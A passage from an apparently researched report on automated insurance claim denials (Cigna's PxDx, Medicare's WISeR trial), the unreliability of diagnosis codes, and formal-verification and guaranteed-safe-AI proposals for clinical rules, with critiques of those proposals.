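In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 of them, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. It is unclear how many claims PxDx approved in the same period, so these figures don't give a denial rate.

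Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by approving claims that have the correct diagnosis codes. It also said that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, objected that the company had been paying all these claims before. Both accounts can be true, because PxDx could pay claims faster than a slow review would and still deny claims that would be paid without any review.

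In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna also maintains that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and resembles processes that CMS has long used. Cigna is right about AI, since nothing in PxDx needs machine learning, but a fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The comparison with CMS is also incomplete. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

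### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case. Courthouse News reports that the patients lost their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the tests. Three of them also had to leave the case after a Cigna medical officer stated that their denials had not come from PxDx.

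Drozd allowed others to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Their plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read this as allowing an automated decision, in Drozd's words, "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and he found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. At that stage a judge assumes that the patients' account of the facts is true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

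Cigna disputes that account. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It says that its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" on the claim before they approve a denial. Even by Cigna's account, the doctors review little beyond the data that the software uses.

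By August 2026, two patients remained in the case and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients' request to represent everyone affected, with written arguments to continue until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### The price of reading a chart

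Insurers' best argument for automation is that manual review is expensive. A conventional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna used to pay for cheap tests without reviewing the claims because that cost less. Muney argues that paying without review wastes money on tests that patients don't need, some of them harmful, and that everyone gains when such spending falls.

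In 2014, Cigna was paying for every autonomic nervous system test, an hour-long check for nerve damage that costs a few hundred dollars. In a presentation, its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. They also warned of "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test to the list.

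If a proper review cost $200, reading all 17,800 files would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save by not paying for the test. That supports Muney's point that individual review is inefficient, but it also means that Cigna could profit from these denials only if nobody spent long on them. Automatic approval doesn't have this problem, because a patient whose claim matches the list has no reason to want a doctor to read the chart.

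### Two patients with the same codes

The plans in the California case cover medically necessary care, and what is necessary depends on the patient. Two women's claims for a vitamin D test might both list fatigue as the only diagnosis. The first woman hardly leaves her flat and eats very little, while the second had a normal result two months ago. A doctor could reasonably order the test for the first and not for the second, but the software receives the same pair of codes for both, so any list will treat one of them wrongly.

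Both women really are tired, so more accurate coding would not solve this. In the earlier cases, a rule failed when a code was false or missing, but a coverage rule can fail even when every code is correct, because the codes leave out what the decision depends on. An insurer could add codes for diet or recent tests to the rule, but it would then depend on someone having recorded them.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test in late 2021 confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which they were unlikely to show before anyone had tested him for one.

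The coding rules make this problem hard to avoid. Outpatient coders are not allowed to code a disease that is only suspected, so a doctor who orders a first test often has only a symptom to put on the form. The diagnosis that would justify the test comes only after the result.

An insurer could make the contract match the rule by promising less. If the contract promised payment only for a published list of code pairs, software could apply the contract exactly. But people buy insurance partly for problems they can't foresee, and many would be unhappy to learn that their plan covers a test only for diseases they already know they have.

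### Who appeals

Van Terheyden took his case to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found, seven months after the blood test, that the test had been necessary. Cigna eventually paid. Van Terheyden is a doctor and was unusually persistent; Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Appeals often succeed. In a follow-up on a congressional inquiry, ProPublica reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization (the insurer's advance permission for a treatment), and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. A 2018 report by federal inspectors found a 75% success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

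These percentages may not hold for people who didn't appeal. If a share *a* of denials leads to an appeal, and a share *r* of appeals succeeds, the share of all denials that reviewers would reverse is between *ar*, if every other denial was right, and *ar* + (1 − *a*), if every other denial was wrong. The table uses the 80% success rate throughout, although the true rate for the last two rows may differ. The 0.2% in the last row comes from federal data on the more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021, as PBS News Hour reported.

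| | Denials appealed | Denials that reviewers would reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | 20% | 16% to 96% |
| PxDx, by Cigna's estimate | 5% | 4% to 99% |
| Federal data for 2021 | 0.2% | 0.2% to nearly 100% |

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, especially if their doctor helps, so the real figure is likely below 80%. But many people with strong cases give up too. Howrigon told ProPublica that insurers know when patients will "grumble but still write a check", and paying may be the sensible choice when the bill is $350. Other patients never see a bill. Cigna says its contracts mostly prevent in-network doctors from charging patients for denied claims. When they do, the doctor or laboratory bears the loss and has to decide whether an appeal is worth the staff time.

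A successful appeal does not always mean the first decision was careless. Cigna says its medical directors will reverse a denial if they receive information that establishes medical necessity. That is a reasonable defence for most kinds of review, but with PxDx the new information may be only the patient's chart, which the former employees say nobody had opened.

### Automatic downcoding

Some insurers also use software to lower the billed level of an office visit, which is called downcoding. The program compares the visit code with the diagnoses on the claim, and if the diagnoses look too simple for that code, the insurer pays for a lower level. This could easily happen with the man who came in about his blood pressure, his knee and his sleep. If his doctor bills 99214 but lists only high blood pressure, the software may treat the visit as a 99213.

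The official level of a visit depends on the doctor's decisions or the total time, and diagnosis codes measure neither. A visit for high blood pressure can take five minutes or forty. Insurers have reason to be suspicious of high-level claims, because the share of high-level visits rose at all six health systems in Trilliant Health's study of AI scribes. But an automatic cut reduces payment equally for a doctor who examined a patient's knee and one who only acknowledged the complaint. Either doctor can send in the notes and ask for the difference, but it is often too small to justify the work.

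### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for only a short list of services. On 1 January 2026 it extended the requirement to more than a dozen other procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a trial called WISeR. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS has encouraged them to use AI. The procedures, which CMS suspects are often wasteful, include knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and steroid injections into the spine.

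WISeR differs from PxDx in two ways that favour the patient. The review usually happens before treatment, which avoids a surprise bill, and the doctor sends medical records along with the codes. The records allow a better decision, but someone or something must interpret their free text, so the decision no longer rests on symbols alone. Reviewing before treatment also means that a wrong denial can delay care. Senator Cantwell's office describes a retired mailman named Edgerly whose back pain kept him at home. A WISeR reviewer refused his injection on 4 March and, after his provider appealed, approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request.

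CMS pays the companies a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), a clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But if WISeR patients appealed as often and as successfully as members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, the companies would still keep their payment for 84% of denials. CMS also adjusts payments for quality, but low scores reduce them by only 5–10%, according to documents obtained by the digital-rights group EFF.

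The first results suggest that the initial reviews were poor. In Texas, reviewers approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that failed the first review. Georgetown CHIR warns that these figures cover one state and a short period. Some requests may also have lacked documents that the requesting doctors supplied later.

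In the first three months, CMS raised concerns in letters to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 requests were still waiting for a decision letter, some after 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three days. In Washington, CMS questioned another company's pattern of denials. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. CMS's letters cover only the opening months, so later performance may be better.

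Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared use of the targeted procedures in the six states with use in other states over the first half of 2026. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while use of services outside the trial didn't change significantly, according to Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. The data included patients with other insurance, so use may have fallen more among Medicare patients. Levin-Scherz considers the procedures low-value, though some patients might benefit from them. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* says the study can't determine whether patients needed the care they went without.

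The WISeR trial may not last until its planned end in 2031. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had approved a spending bill that would defund the trial. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law, which leaves WISeR running and expires on 11 December 2026.

### Laws that require a clinician

Patients suing Cigna say California law requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states where AI alone may not deny a request on medical grounds. All three are in the WISeR trial. State insurance laws don't govern traditional Medicare, but CMS imposes a similar requirement on the companies in the trial.

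A designer could write such a law as a formula. If *c* is a claim and *m* a licensed clinician,

∀*c*: Denied(*c*) → ∃*m* Signed(*m*, *c*).

Software can enforce this by refusing to send a denial letter without a signature, and a verifier can prove that it always does. PxDx, as ProPublica describes it, would satisfy the formula for all 300,000 denials. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with a law that calls for objective, flexible evaluation. But a program can record a signature much more easily than an evaluation.

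A stricter rule could require the clinician to keep the chart open for two minutes. At that pace, 300,000 denials would take 10,000 hours instead of 100, so the insurer would probably drop many cheap tests from its list. The rule might therefore help patients even if some doctors spent the two minutes on something else.

### How doctors and insurers adjust to each other

The hospitals in Dafny's study changed their codes when Medicare changed its prices. A coverage rule sets the price of some code pairs at zero, so doctors' offices very likely respond too. They can tell what to change because Cigna has said that it approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Under the simple rule, an extra code can never turn a payment into a denial, so listing more diagnoses is always safer.

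Imagine doctors order 1,000 vitamin D tests before the hypothetical insurer introduces its rule. They list osteoporosis for 300 patients, 270 of whom have it, and only fatigue for the other 700. After a year of denials, offices add the osteoporosis code for another 200 patients. For 40 of them, the offices are correcting an omission, but for the other 160 they overinterpret a vague remark about weak bones. The code now appears on 500 claims, of which 310 are right, so its positive predictive value has fallen from 90% to 62%.

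The insurer notices the increase and asks for a bone scan as well. Doctors who want the vitamin D test then have a reason to order the scan, so the new rule may cost more than the tests it prevents. Software makes each round faster because an insurer can change its list overnight, and the hospitals' AI coding tools described earlier can learn from denied claims which diagnoses to suggest.

WISeR could produce a similar response. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that CMS planned to exempt doctors from July 2026 if reviewers authorized at least 90% of their services. This spares reliable doctors a lot of paperwork but also rewards those who learn which phrases the reviewing software accepts. Once a doctor is exempt, CMS has fewer reviews that could show a change in that doctor's habits.

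The insurer can rerun its proof of consistency and completeness after every change to the list, and the proof will succeed each time. It would also need to remeasure, separately for vitamin D claims, how many patients with the osteoporosis code have the disease, because the same code could still be 90% accurate on broken-hip claims, where nobody needed it to get a blood test paid for.

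## Proposals to prove clinical decisions safe

An insurer can prove that its payment rule is consistent because the rule concerns only codes, but researchers who want safety guarantees for AI usually hope to prove something about patients. Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of guaranteed safe AI, one of which is a medical diagnosis agent.

The specification requires the agent to "precisely diagnose diseases based on the presenting symptoms of the patient", explain their causes and recommend effective treatment. Its world model describes the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. It takes diagnostic notes and medical images as inputs.

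The agent in the example would therefore have to interpret free text and pictures, the hardest kinds of input to specify, rather than clean symbols. The world model also doesn't cover how people write records. With a perfect model of the heart and lungs, the agent could predict what antibiotics would do for the 74-year-old with the hazy X-ray if she had pneumonia. But its information about her would come partly from the notes of a busy doctor who never asked about her appetite.

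Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this problem in a footnote. Even a perfect model of physics can't show whether a molecule is toxic to humans without facts about human cells, which someone has to infer from data. A diagnosis agent must likewise infer the patient's present condition, and much of its data comes from the record. Their self-driving car example is more complete, since its world model includes the car's other components, and monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. A medical equivalent would have to model clinicians, coders and forms as well as the patient's organs.

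The specification is also too demanding. Diagnoses are rarely certain, so no system could meet a requirement to always diagnose precisely. A more realistic rule might require the agent to refer a patient to a doctor whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous disease. However, the example is only a few lines long, and some of the eight examples are deliberately ambitious.

### Where a coded-record system would rank

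Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to coded records.

| Level | World model | Possible version for coded records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit | The program treats every code as true |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network learns from old records to predict new ones |
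| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, tested against human-made ones | AI proposes models of how illness leads to codes, and researchers compare them with accuracy studies |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Clinicians and coders audit a model of who records what, and why |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Out of reach for people's coding habits |
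| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A rule about codes alone |

The kidney rule from the start of the report can be at either end of this scale, depending on how it is read. It is at level 5 if it is only about the code N18.5, because it then holds in every possible world. Reading it as a promise about patients with stage 5 kidney disease puts it at level 0, since the promise relies on an unstated assumption about the record. A supplier could truthfully advertise a level 5 guarantee about the code to customers who think it covers patients with the disease.

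One system can model different things at different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might model sensors at level 5 but could not model social phenomena as rigorously. Record-keeping is a social phenomenon, so level 3 is probably the highest level achievable for it. The experts would need to know how often each condition goes unrecorded, which varies between hospitals and over time.

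Coded records do much better on the other two components, the specification and the verifier. The kidney rule is a hand-written rule for a limited property, which makes it a level 3 specification on a scale that goes up to 7. "Precisely diagnose diseases" would be only level 2 if a black-box AI had to interpret the phrase. The verifier can reach level 10, the highest, which requires a proof short enough for people to read and check, because the proof of the penicillin rule takes only a few lines.

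### Proving that the rules are right

Researchers were verifying medical guidelines long before the current interest in AI safety. In the early 2000s, a European project called Protocure translated an American guideline on jaundice in newborn babies into a formal language and used a theorem prover to check its properties. Such work can expose gaps and contradictions in a guideline, but it doesn't check whether the baby's test results are correct.

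Employees of Waymark, a company that provides health and social services to people on Medicaid, have since applied the ideas of guaranteed safe AI to clinical rules. For *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* (2026), they built 832 small sets of rules, each with a safety property, such as never recommending two drugs that are dangerous together. Some sets follow a patient over several visits. For example, if the record of one visit shows that a patient has nowhere to live, the software must keep that need open until someone resolves it.

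The researchers used Z3, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. They gave it the rules and used it to search for an input that breaks the safety property. If Z3 finds one, they can run the rules on that input and see the failure. If it shows there is none, the property holds for every possible input. The table compares Z3 with other ways of finding the 612 rule sets that contained a violation.

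| Method | Violations found (of 612) | Wrong verdicts | Seconds per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 | 0 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.5, a leading language model | 612 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 602 | 17 | 30.2 |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 43 | 0.004 |

Random tests tend to miss faults that need many conditions at once. If a fault needs six conditions and each holds independently in a quarter of inputs, only one input in 4,096 shows the fault, and a thousand random tests would miss it about 78% of the time. Three physicians also reviewed 30 of the rule sets. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations, but only one of the four that involved six conditions.

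GPT-5.5 did as well as Z3, but its verdicts are not proofs, so a hospital would have no guarantee that the model's next verdict was correct. Verification software can also have bugs. During the evaluation, the researchers found that their own program reported "safe" when Z3 ran out of time, and they fixed it. The rule sets were small enough for the researchers to find the right answers by exhaustive search, so a solver would be more useful for larger ones.

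The researchers also encoded three published guidelines. One covers babies aged 8 to 60 days who have a fever but look well. Babies aged 21 days or younger must be admitted, and no baby may go home with a positive urine test or a high-risk value for temperature or any of three blood markers. Z3 proved that the encoded rules meet these requirements for all 1,696 combinations of age and results. When the researchers deliberately left out one blood marker, the count of white cells called neutrophils, Z3 found a case in which the faulty rules would send home a 22-day-old with a high count. In another test, they replaced "or" with "and" in a rule about severe high blood pressure in pregnancy. Z3 found a case in which a patient would go untreated because only one of her two readings was too high. Programmers easily make such mistakes, and a hospital would benefit from catching them.

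The number 1,696 is 53 ages multiplied by the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no results. That apparently leaves no value for a test that nobody ordered, so the proof covers only babies with a complete set of results. The benchmark's triage rules are more careful, because marking an important fact as unknown must never make a patient seem less urgent. This would be a good rule for health records too, but the record has to show that the fact is unknown. A missing diagnosis code can mean either that the patient doesn't have the disease or that nobody coded it.

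The project used no patient data and no live system, and its researchers say they did not prove that their rules match any deployed system.

### Restricting the evidence that a rule may use

A rule can be logically sound and still rely on the wrong kind of evidence. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) proposes using meta-predicates to catch this before anyone uses the rule. A predicate is a condition that is true or false, such as "this variant is common", and a meta-predicate restricts which predicates a rule may contain.

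The test case is a set of rules for finding genetic variants that might cause disease. Each data field has labels for its purpose, subject area, biological scale and the method that produced it. If someone changed a rule about single variants to use a measure of the whole gene, the software would reject the rule before processing any variants. Older languages for clinical rules check that a rule is well formed and, in most cases, that it uses the right data types, but they don't check whether the evidence is appropriate.

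Bouzinier and colleagues ran the rules on a public reference dataset of 5.6 million variants, and the rules selected 55. The program tries the rules in a fixed order and the first one that applies decides the outcome, so anyone can see why it selected a variant. In the published example, 13 rules did not apply to a variant and the 14th selected it because of how the person had inherited it. This shows that the method runs on real genetic data, but doesn't test whether it prevents bad medical decisions. Bouzinier and colleagues call it a proof of concept and invite others to test it in clinical practice.

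The rules operate on data that someone has already prepared. This is less of a problem in genetics, because the first rule rejects variants with poor data quality, but a diagnosis code has no quality score that a rule could check.

The same idea would be useful for health records. A hospital could label each diagnosis with its source, such as a specialist, an emergency clinician, a coder or an insurer's chart review, and bar treatment rules from using any diagnosis that appears only in a chart review. CMS is introducing a similar restriction for payments by excluding diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews. But many records lack these labels. In Tasmania's emergency departments, for example, the system doesn't record who entered a code. A wrong diagnosis from a permitted source would also still pass the check.

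### Turning a patient's story into symbols

Patients and doctors mostly communicate in sentences and pictures. Two other projects from 2026 use language models to convert free text into symbols that a program can reason about. This makes formal reasoning possible for many more cases, but each proof depends on the model converting the text correctly.

Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) present VerClin, a system that answers medical questions, in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*. A language model turns each guideline into logical conditions for when it applies and when it doesn't. A language model also breaks the patient's conversation into separate claims, each linked to the words that support it. A program without any machine learning then compares the claims with the conditions.

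In one invented case, a 52-year-old man has had tightness in his chest for four days, mostly when he climbs stairs. His first blood test for heart damage is normal. He also has a sore calf after a 13-hour flight, which could be a sign that a blood clot has travelled to his lungs. A language model that looks for the most likely explanation might base its answer on the normal test and recommend sending him home. VerClin keeps the flight and the calf pain as separate evidence, so the guideline on blood clots can still apply.

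VerClin gives each condition one of four values: supported, contradicted, both or unknown. A condition with several parts is supported only if every part is. These values suit medical records well because they distinguish missing information from a negative result. But if a guideline applies and one of its exclusions is unknown, the guideline still passes the formal stage. For example, a guideline that recommends penicillin except for patients with an allergy would pass even if nobody had mentioned allergies. A later stage, in which language models play the part of specialists, could still reject the recommendation.

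The program gives each accepted guideline a rank *d*, where lower numbers come first:

*d* = 1 + ρ + σ.

Here ρ runs from 0 for critical guidance to 3 for low-priority guidance, and σ from 0 for strong evidence that the guideline applies to 2 for weak evidence. Critical guidance with weak evidence ranks 3, ahead of low-priority guidance with strong evidence, which ranks 4. Dangerous but unlikely conditions therefore appear early in the material that the language model GPT-5.2 uses to write the answer. Fan and colleagues say that this ordering is not a formally verified safety guarantee, and no program checks the final answer.

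VerClin was tested on three collections of medical questions against GPT-5.2 alone and against a simpler system that looks up five relevant guideline texts and gives them to GPT-5.2.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med (reasoning and safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 40.4 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with five guideline texts | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
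| VerClin | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

VerClin scored higher than simple lookup on two of the three benchmarks. However, its guidelines came from material supplied with the benchmarks, and the researchers refined the system using its failures on them. They acknowledge that they had fitted the system to the tests that produced these scores. On HealthBench Professional, the score fell to 65.6, below that of simple lookup, when they stopped a language model from filling in conditions that the logic had left unknown. The system's advantage therefore depends heavily on the language model's judgements, which nobody has proved correct. VerClin also treats what the patient says as evidence and cannot check it independently.

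The other project checks AI-written reports on chest X-rays. A radiology report has a "findings" section, which describes what is visible, and an "impression", which gives the diagnosis. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, test whether the diagnosis follows from the findings. One language model converts the findings into a list of yes-or-no facts. Another drafted the medical rules that link facts to diagnoses, and clinicians corrected them. If *F* stands for the facts, *K* for the rules and *D* for a diagnosis, Z3 checks whether

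*F* ∧ *K* ∧ ¬*D*

can be true, meaning that the facts and rules hold but the patient doesn't have the diagnosis. If this is impossible, the diagnosis follows from the findings. If it is possible, the findings don't prove the diagnosis. The same check can also reveal a diagnosis that the AI should have drawn from its own findings but left out.

Singh and colleagues tested seven AI models on five collections of X-rays. On average, between 95.6% and 99.4% of the models' diagnoses followed from their findings. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model whose diagnoses most consistently followed from its findings, left out about 13% of the diagnoses that those findings implied.

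Deleting the unsupported diagnoses had mixed results when the researchers compared the reports with known labels. With one model, MedGemma-27B, on one collection, the share of reported diagnoses that were correct rose by 17.8 percentage points, while the share of real diseases that the model reported fell by 3.3 points. With another model, Lingshu-7B, on a different collection, the gain was only 0.3 points and the loss was 9.2. Singh and colleagues consider the loss worthwhile because false diagnoses lead to unnecessary procedures, but a hospital would hardly accept the second trade. (Even after the deletions, they report that only 93% to 98% of diagnoses were supported. By their own definition this should be 100%, so the figures are hard to interpret.)

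The guarantee depends on the AI seeing the X-ray correctly. If it mistakes fluid from a failing heart for a sign of pneumonia, the check will confirm that pneumonia follows from the mistaken finding. Singh and colleagues leave checking the findings to a radiologist. The guarantee also depends on the translation into facts. Experts found no errors in a sample of 100 translations, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

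For use on health records, the method's most questionable assumption is that a finding is absent if the report doesn't mention it. Singh and colleagues justify this by the convention that radiologists mention every significant finding. Coders have no such convention for diagnoses, so a program making the same assumption would have counted most kidney patients in Alberta in 2022 as free of the disease. VerClin's "unknown" is safer for records, though it lets the program draw fewer conclusions.

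### ARIA moves from healthcare to cybersecurity

David Dalrymple, the first author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, directed a £59 million programme to develop the idea at ARIA, a British public research agency. ARIA's 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, included healthcare among its target domains. Possible projects included controlling medical devices, adjusting clinical trials while they run, organising triage, and combining health data that people usually merge by hand to avoid mistakes.

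The call also described a suitable domain as one where measuring the relevant facts is not one of the main problems. The data should be free of systematic bias, or the team should have a plan for dealing with it. Diagnosis codes would meet both criteria poorly, because doctors often cannot measure directly whether a patient has a disease, and payment rules bias the codes in a known direction.

One of the funded projects concerned clinical trial design. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs trials, announced that it would work with Nobuko Yoshida's research group at Oxford on a system that recommends good practice to trial designers, with verifiable safety guarantees. The announcement gives the project's aims but no results. Mistakes are easier to catch in trial design than in treatment, because researchers have time to examine a plan before any patient is affected.

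In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme and decided to expand its tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the plan changed because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

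In May 2026 the programme's next director, Ammann, made this choice of field official in *Safeguarded AI*, which names cybersecurity as the initial focus. Clinical trials, medical devices, triage and the integration of health records remain on a long list of possible applications. The agency had left verified software out of its 2024 call because AI researchers already regarded it as possible and valuable. By 2026 Ammann considered verified software urgent because AI was making cyberattacks easier, and thought AI could make proofs about software much cheaper.

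These reasons don't imply that the healthcare projects failed, but it is easier to prove things about software. A firewall's rules are about the data packets it receives, which can all be inspected, whereas a rule about a diagnosis code is usually meant to protect a person, and the code may describe that person wrongly.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the safety problem and "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

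Andrew Dickson made a similar objection in 2024. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, quotes it at length. Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world can cover only simplified and uncertain descriptions of it, and that they need detailed data about its starting state. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that certain bugs would not make it fail, but not that the rover would land safely.

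This objection applies closely to health records. The payment software that assigns a hospital stay to a DRG is like the rover's program, and the patient's health is like the landing. The starting state is the patient's condition, which the record often describes badly. Ammann concedes part of the point, writing that as proofs become easier to produce, people's trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have three main replies, which work better for some uses of records than for others.

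*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that a model can include uncertainty and need not be exact, as long as everything in it is true. For example, it might include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. Agustin Martinez Suñe adds, in a comment on Dickson's essay, that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

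This is a good answer to the charge that the approach demands perfect knowledge, but the limits have to be narrow enough to be useful. In the Alberta charts from 2022, about 12% of patients without a kidney code had kidney disease, hardly less than the 13.9% among all patients. A sound model of those hospitals would have to allow for this, so software could conclude almost nothing from a missing code. A recorded kidney code was much more informative, since nearly all the patients who had one had the disease. The answer therefore works for some rules but not others, even when they use the same code.

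Supporters also reply that a guaranteed safe system has explicit assumptions, which people can challenge in advance and software can monitor afterwards. The chance to challenge assumptions in advance is a real benefit for health records. Epic's original sepsis model, for example, relied on the unstated assumption that hospital bills identify the patients with sepsis. If Epic had needed to state and defend that assumption, hospitals could have asked for evidence before installing the model.

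A clinical AI system that relies on coded records is harder to monitor than a robot. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions a table-tennis robot that learned in a simulation with a simplified model of the bat's rubber. If the real ball moved differently from the simulation, a monitor could detect the difference and switch to a safer controller, because the ball's position is measured within a fraction of a second. A hospital may never find out whether a woman with the anaemia code was really anaemic, and a monitor that has only the codes cannot check them against anything.

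A monitor could do more where an independent measurement exists. It could compare kidney codes with blood tests, or detect that a patient with a penicillin allergy entry has taken amoxicillin several times without a reaction. It would be less reliable for sepsis, because doctors order the tests that could reveal a missed case only when they already suspect something. Stopping safely is easier in healthcare than in driving, because a prescribing system can often stop and ask a doctor or order a test. A car's software cannot safely switch itself off at high speed, so Dalrymple and colleagues require a trustworthy backup.

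Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This would suit codes, whose accuracy changes over time, but only if someone reviewed a new sample of charts before each renewal. These reviews cost money, and the system could still be wrong between them.

The remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, so guaranteed safe AI is no worse in this respect than the alternatives. This is right if the alternative is another program that reads the same codes, since testing software on old records also assumes that those records are accurate and that future ones will be similar. The reply is less convincing if the alternative is a clinician, who also makes assumptions but can examine the patient or question the entry, like the pharmacist who doubts a penicillamine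 allergy.

A working example would do more to settle the argument than further replies, but none of the projects described here is a guaranteed safe system that runs on coded health records. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* comes closest because it proves safety properties of clinical rules for every possible input. However, those inputs are invented, and its model does not include clinicians or coders who could enter them wrongly.

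## What the cases share and how they differ

If the records were real instead of invented, a guarantee about clinical rules would depend on who entered each code and why. The table compares seven kinds of entry from the earlier sections.

| Entry | Who enters it | Pressure on them | Usual error | Is the error stable? | Can anyone check the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diagnosis in Tasmania | Clinicians | They need a code before the patient can leave | Too vague | Unknown, measured once | Partly, because experts often disagree |
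| Kidney disease in Alberta's hospitals | Hospital coders | Little time, and often no duty to code it | Missing | No, it grew sharply from 2003 to 2022 | Yes, with blood and urine tests |
| Anaemia after childbirth | Doctors and coders, often prompted by software | Higher payment to the hospital | Probably too many codes | No, use tripled at some hospitals | Yes, once people agree on a threshold |
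| Medicare Advantage diagnoses | Doctors, visiting nurses and insurers' chart reviewers | Higher payment to the insurer | Probably too many codes | No, it changes with the payment rules | For some conditions |
| Sepsis | Doctors and coders | Definitions that change and conflict | Missing | No | Only by expert judgement |
| Penicillin allergy | Doctors and nurses, often from patients' memories | Caution, and reluctance to delete | False entries | Entries stay while allergies fade | Usually, with a test dose |
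| Diagnosis on a claim for a test | The doctor's office | The insurer rejects some codes | Probably drifts towards codes that the insurer accepts | Probably not | Often, but a true code may not settle the claim |

Almost none of these people enter codes with a later program in mind. They tend to enter more codes when codes bring in money and fewer when they are short of time, so kidney disease can be recorded too often or too rarely. Alberta's coders left out most cases, but Medicare Advantage insurers reported moderate kidney disease far more often than traditional Medicare did. A designer therefore can't assume that a code errs in the same direction in two places, let alone at the same rate.

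The last column matters most for a safety guarantee, because a designer needs a measured error rate to put into the world model. Researchers could measure that rate for anaemia, kidney disease or penicillin allergy if someone paid for the tests. For sepsis, the rate would depend on which experts reviewed the cases and which definition they used.

### How often a proved rule would fail

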